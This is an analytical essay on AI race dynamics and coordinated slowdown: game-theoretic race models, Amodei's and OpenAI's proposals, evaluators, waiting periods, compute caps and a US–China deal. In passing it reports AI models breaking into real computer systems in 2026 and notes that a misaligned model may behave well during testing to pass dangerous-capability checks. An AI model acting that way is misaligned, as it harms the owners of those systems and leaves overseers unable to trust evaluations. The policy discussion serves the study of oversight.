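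Even this reluctance would be hard to defend if Anthropic stopped believing that AI can be built safely. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he holds that belief, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The AI Futures Project is much less optimistic. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any company's lead. If Anthropic agreed with him, staying at the frontier to influence others would mean helping to build something it did not know how to make safe, and its rivals' carelessness would do little to justify this.

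## What would coordinated restraint add, and would it hold?

If a careful developer's nearest rival contains its model too, the delay lasts until the next unrestricted model arrives. The arrival calculation gave an expected delay of 3.9 months, assuming containment that would hold for a year, an American rival three months behind and a q of 0.9. If every American developer followed the same rule, the nearest unrestricted rival would be Chinese. On Epoch AI's average, that rival would be about seven months behind, and the expected delay would rise to 7.5 months. If Chinese developers joined too, and everyone's containment held, the delay would be the full 12 months.

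A rule gains less time if someone may break it. If there were a 30 per cent chance that the American rival cheated, the 7.5 months would fall to 6.4, which is still much better than acting alone. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all voiced support in September 2026 for slower development. But companies can still end up racing fast even if they would all prefer to go slower.

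### Why developers race when they would rather not

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as such a dilemma and rejects it, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race and partly because the rewards may be smaller than they look. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that the dilemma disappears when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits. Each firm then prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

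An agreement is harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma, because it needs penalties to deter firms that would gain by cheating. If each firm wants to stop as long as the others do, the agreement mainly needs a way to verify that they have stopped. If the firms can't observe one another well, *Racing to Ruin* predicts a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that another will give up first.

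*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can reduce safety even when every team fears disaster. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

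A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. A team that builds a working AI gets 1, and the others get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is s × e × ε/μ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, which it would have done anyway with probability 1/n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose that level, or full safety if it exceeds 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams choose full safety, but five choose 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60 per cent.

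The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams nearly always does. In these examples, more knowledge also raises it. When every team's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but its safety level is only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in skill over the runner-up and e is the level of enmity. With e at 1, a team that leads by 0.3 takes a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

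Public knowledge can be safer when skill matters little and enmity is low. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams face a 56 per cent risk if each knows only its own skill, and 42 per cent if everything is public.

When teams know only their own skill, the weaker ones take bigger risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports something similar in people. Participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They were playing a simplified game, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly an AI company would react.

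### What the model leaves out

Some of Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions fit the present race poorly. They assume that even the smallest advantage wins the race outright, but the top place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times in a little over two years. They also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in 2026 AI models from four companies broke into real systems. Finally, they assume that each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do.

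In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) drop the assumption that the smallest advantage decides everything. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. They also find that information about rivals can reduce or increase the danger, because competitors cut fewer corners when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. When small leads aren't very decisive, the first effect is larger, so openness makes the race safer. This has probably been true of AI companies until now, since a company that loses first place can regain it within weeks. Recursive self-improvement could make small leads far more decisive.

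Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low compared with the profits, both firms race. If it is high, racing can't last as an equilibrium. The leader stops some distance ahead of safety research and waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. Equally advanced firms race until they reach the level of safety research, then advance only as fast as it does. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself, so what each firm expects of the other may determine which one occurs.

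In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the information is used differently in each model. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model use it to judge how little safety they need to give up to win, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's use it to catch a rival breaking an understanding. An agreement would therefore work best if it revealed whether companies are keeping the rules, but not exactly how close each one is to the next breakthrough.

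Gan estimates how much a binding rule could achieve when three companies race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common rule, it doesn't matter to the companies as a group which of them wins, so each month of delay loses them only about 0.25 per cent of the value of success. Without the rule, a company that delays also risks losing to a rival, and it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. It will accept another month's delay only if that month removes about 33 times as much danger as the group would require.

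| Arrangement in Gan's model | Months to complete the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The 75 per cent comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages. The 69-month result requires companies to cut capability research from half their computing power to 0.06 per cent, which is close to stopping it. Even so, the rule serves only the companies' own interests. Gan doesn't count harm to anyone else, and counting it would favour going slower still.

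In the model, a promise to follow such a rule wouldn't hold by itself, because each company could gain by speeding up again. If only one company adopts the slow rate, its rivals slow down too, but not all the way to that rate.

### Promises that rivals match

The mildest form of coordination is a voluntary promise that other companies copy. It binds only those who make it, and they can withdraw it. The first step of the plan Amodei published in September 2026 was meant to make such promises easier to check. Each company would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company followed its safety rules, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

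Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and METR became its outside assessor in October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

An embedded evaluator could have noticed much of what outsiders learned late in 2026, such as that a model had been breaking into computers for months. But METR can only report, without the regulatory powers of a bank supervisor. A company that disliked its evaluator could restrict the evaluator's access or find a more lenient one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic's proposal for legislation in June tried to prevent this by having someone other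 than the company rate and assign evaluators, who would have no financial ties to it.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which turns some of these ideas into a shared commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In his model, each company still gains as much as before by going faster, so the accord doesn't slow the race.

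The accord could still reduce the danger if the audits made companies work harder on safety. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the companies race faster in response. But nothing in the accord requires an increase that large, and it binds no Chinese developer.

Companies could instead all publish their capability findings immediately, so that none could get ahead. Gan finds that this would slow them to the same pace as a common rule, because extra research would advance everyone equally. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. Any delay in publishing would also restore part of the advantage of being first.

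### Pausing together when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose an agreement under which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers then study what the model can do, put precautions in place, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

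The proposal has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement with one another to pause. They could all use the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed its tests. A law could also require them to test and pause.

This scheme deals with erosion more directly than a general promise to be careful, because a discovery at one company stops the others before they reach the same point. But a company that expects its model to fail the tests may test less thoroughly, and a rival may argue that its own work isn't related. A shared auditor would make both evasions harder. The tests may also not reveal misalignment. Alaga and Schuett's scheme tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model can have without being misaligned, and a misaligned model may behave well during testing.

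Antitrust law could prevent the developers from making such an agreement. The Sherman Act forbids competitors in the United States to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement among the leading companies to postpone better products could look much like one. A safety motive might not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' agreement not to compete on price. An agreement to pause after a failed test is different, and a court might treat it more leniently, but few companies would want to be the first to find out in court. Using a shared auditor wouldn't necessarily help, since a court could still find that the companies had agreed among themselves.

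Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman thinks companies can begin without an antitrust exemption or new legislation, according to The Free Press Journal. They may both be right, because hiring auditors and publishing safety methods carry little antitrust risk, while an agreement on how fast to develop new models carries a great deal. A law requiring every company to pause would remove most of that risk, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with one another.

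### A waiting period in law

The second step of Amodei's September plan was for companies and governments in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limit the rate of progress. On 30 November he published an outline of an American law to do this. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators. When a model reached certain capability thresholds, the company would have to improve safety and security to match before continuing development.

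The law would also impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make later models more capable. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are highly uncertain. They also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid the wait by improving its model in steps, none "significantly" better than the last.

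The wait would restrict only research. If a rival's new model were misaligned, the wait would postpone its successors but wouldn't protect the rival's customers from the model itself. The power to block releases and internal use would protect them, so that power matters more to a developer whose immediate fear is a rival's existing model.

Lifland supports this power but expects bitter disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also thinks a federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes him on both points with approval.

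OpenAI has proposed a weaker role for government. Its June 2026 blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, but would not let CAISI approve or block them, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. It would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology objects in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the blueprint sets out this override in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors on which the rest depends.

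### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Altman and Brockman published a different proposal on 30 November, hours after Amodei's. They want developers to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise the limit as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

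One proposal is to measure capability by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, and Amodei has welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure.

But perplexity would be a weak basis for a limit that companies want to evade. Pachocki, who first put forward the idea, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what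 would happen to a company that crossed it. Because it would be an agreement between companies, with no specific role for government, it might also conflict with antitrust law.

### Caps on computing power

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development than require them to show that each model is safe. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses, but very few people have the expertise to judge a company's argument about a new model's hidden aims. A cap would also apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous.

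A moderate cap on the computing power used for capability research would delay the transition only slightly. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its computing power used for this research takes 22 months to complete the transition instead of 18. The delay is short because research has diminishing returns to computing power and the company keeps adding chips. A cap would have to be severe to delay the transition by years, and governments would have to keep it in place as the commercial rewards for breaking it grew.

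Checking compliance would also be harder than counting chips, because the same chips are used to serve customers, train new models and run safety experiments. An inspector would have to know what each chip was doing. A company could disguise research as customer use or rent chips abroad. It could also find more efficient methods, which would gradually weaken the cap without violating it. If the cap bound only American companies, it would reduce their lead over Chinese ones, given the earlier figures on computing power.

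Amodei prefers to tie limits to each model's capabilities and safeguards. That would reward companies for developing better safety methods by letting them move faster. It would also leave the decision on limits to whoever judged the safeguards. Gan describes the AI Futures Project's own worked example, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. In the example, this system reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent.

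### An agreement with China

American rules would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so Amodei's third step is to seek coordination with China while keeping controls on chip exports. He applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. When the United States announced the hotline in September, it also announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its own statement, the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

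One country could use a hotline to warn the other that it had lost control of a system, and regular talks might lead to something stronger. Neither would limit how fast anyone develops AI or let inspectors into a data centre. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing makes cooperation on safety research harder and encourages secrecy, so waiting to negotiate has drawbacks.

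The AI Futures Project favours a formal deal. One model is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues that Lifland calls Plan S. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used in training and prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer. Members could keep using existing, safe AI systems. Because the two governments don't trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how they were used.

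A country could still hide chips, or carry out forbidden research on a small number of them. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been sufficient with the technology of 2025, but admit that better training methods could weaken it and that the political will didn't exist. Other countries would matter too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of them could afford to train a frontier model, which is why the agreement relies so heavily on chips, but more could try as training became more efficient.

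### Months or years?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce them. He considers a halt infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

Lifland's estimate is many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China. He proposes that American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The United States would then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China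 down.

The riskiest part of this plan is that the pause would come before the agreement. China might see the pause as proof that the Americans believed their own warnings, or as a chance to catch up. Amodei's approach avoids that risk, but if Lifland is right about how much time is needed, a waiting period that delays dangerous AI by five months falls far short.

The argument for "very small" risk is thin. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it, and that Amodei has to believe it to justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgment, but it has some support, because companies kept finding faults in 2026 that their own audits had missed. Amodei's proposed law could accommodate either view, because an agency could keep extending the waiting period if research went badly. The agency would need enough independence to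 say that research was going badly while companies were losing money. It would also need China to be slowing down, or be willing to let China catch up.

Some American politicians want to go further than either of them. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

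### Those who reject slowing down

Others distrust the people who would write or enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects that rules requiring armies of lawyers will protect the largest companies from new competitors. This is a serious concern because Anthropic and OpenAI are helping to design rules for an industry they lead. But Gan's model suggests that the interests of incumbents and the public might partly coincide, because companies in it race less dangerously when there are fewer of them.

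Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, argued against imposing safety standards then, mainly on the grounds that policymakers probably couldn't design good ones. It acknowledged that the public was relying on faith in the companies. The incidents since then have weakened the case for that faith without making good standards easier to write.

Because of China, President Trump opposes slowing AI development. In September he rejected calls to do so, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. His administration's accord with the companies and its hotline with China are consistent with this view, since neither imposes a slower pace. The Chinese government has agreed to talk, but it did not publicly commit to a limit in its September statement.

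Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. This may improve the chances of a law like the one Amodei outlined, but such a law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
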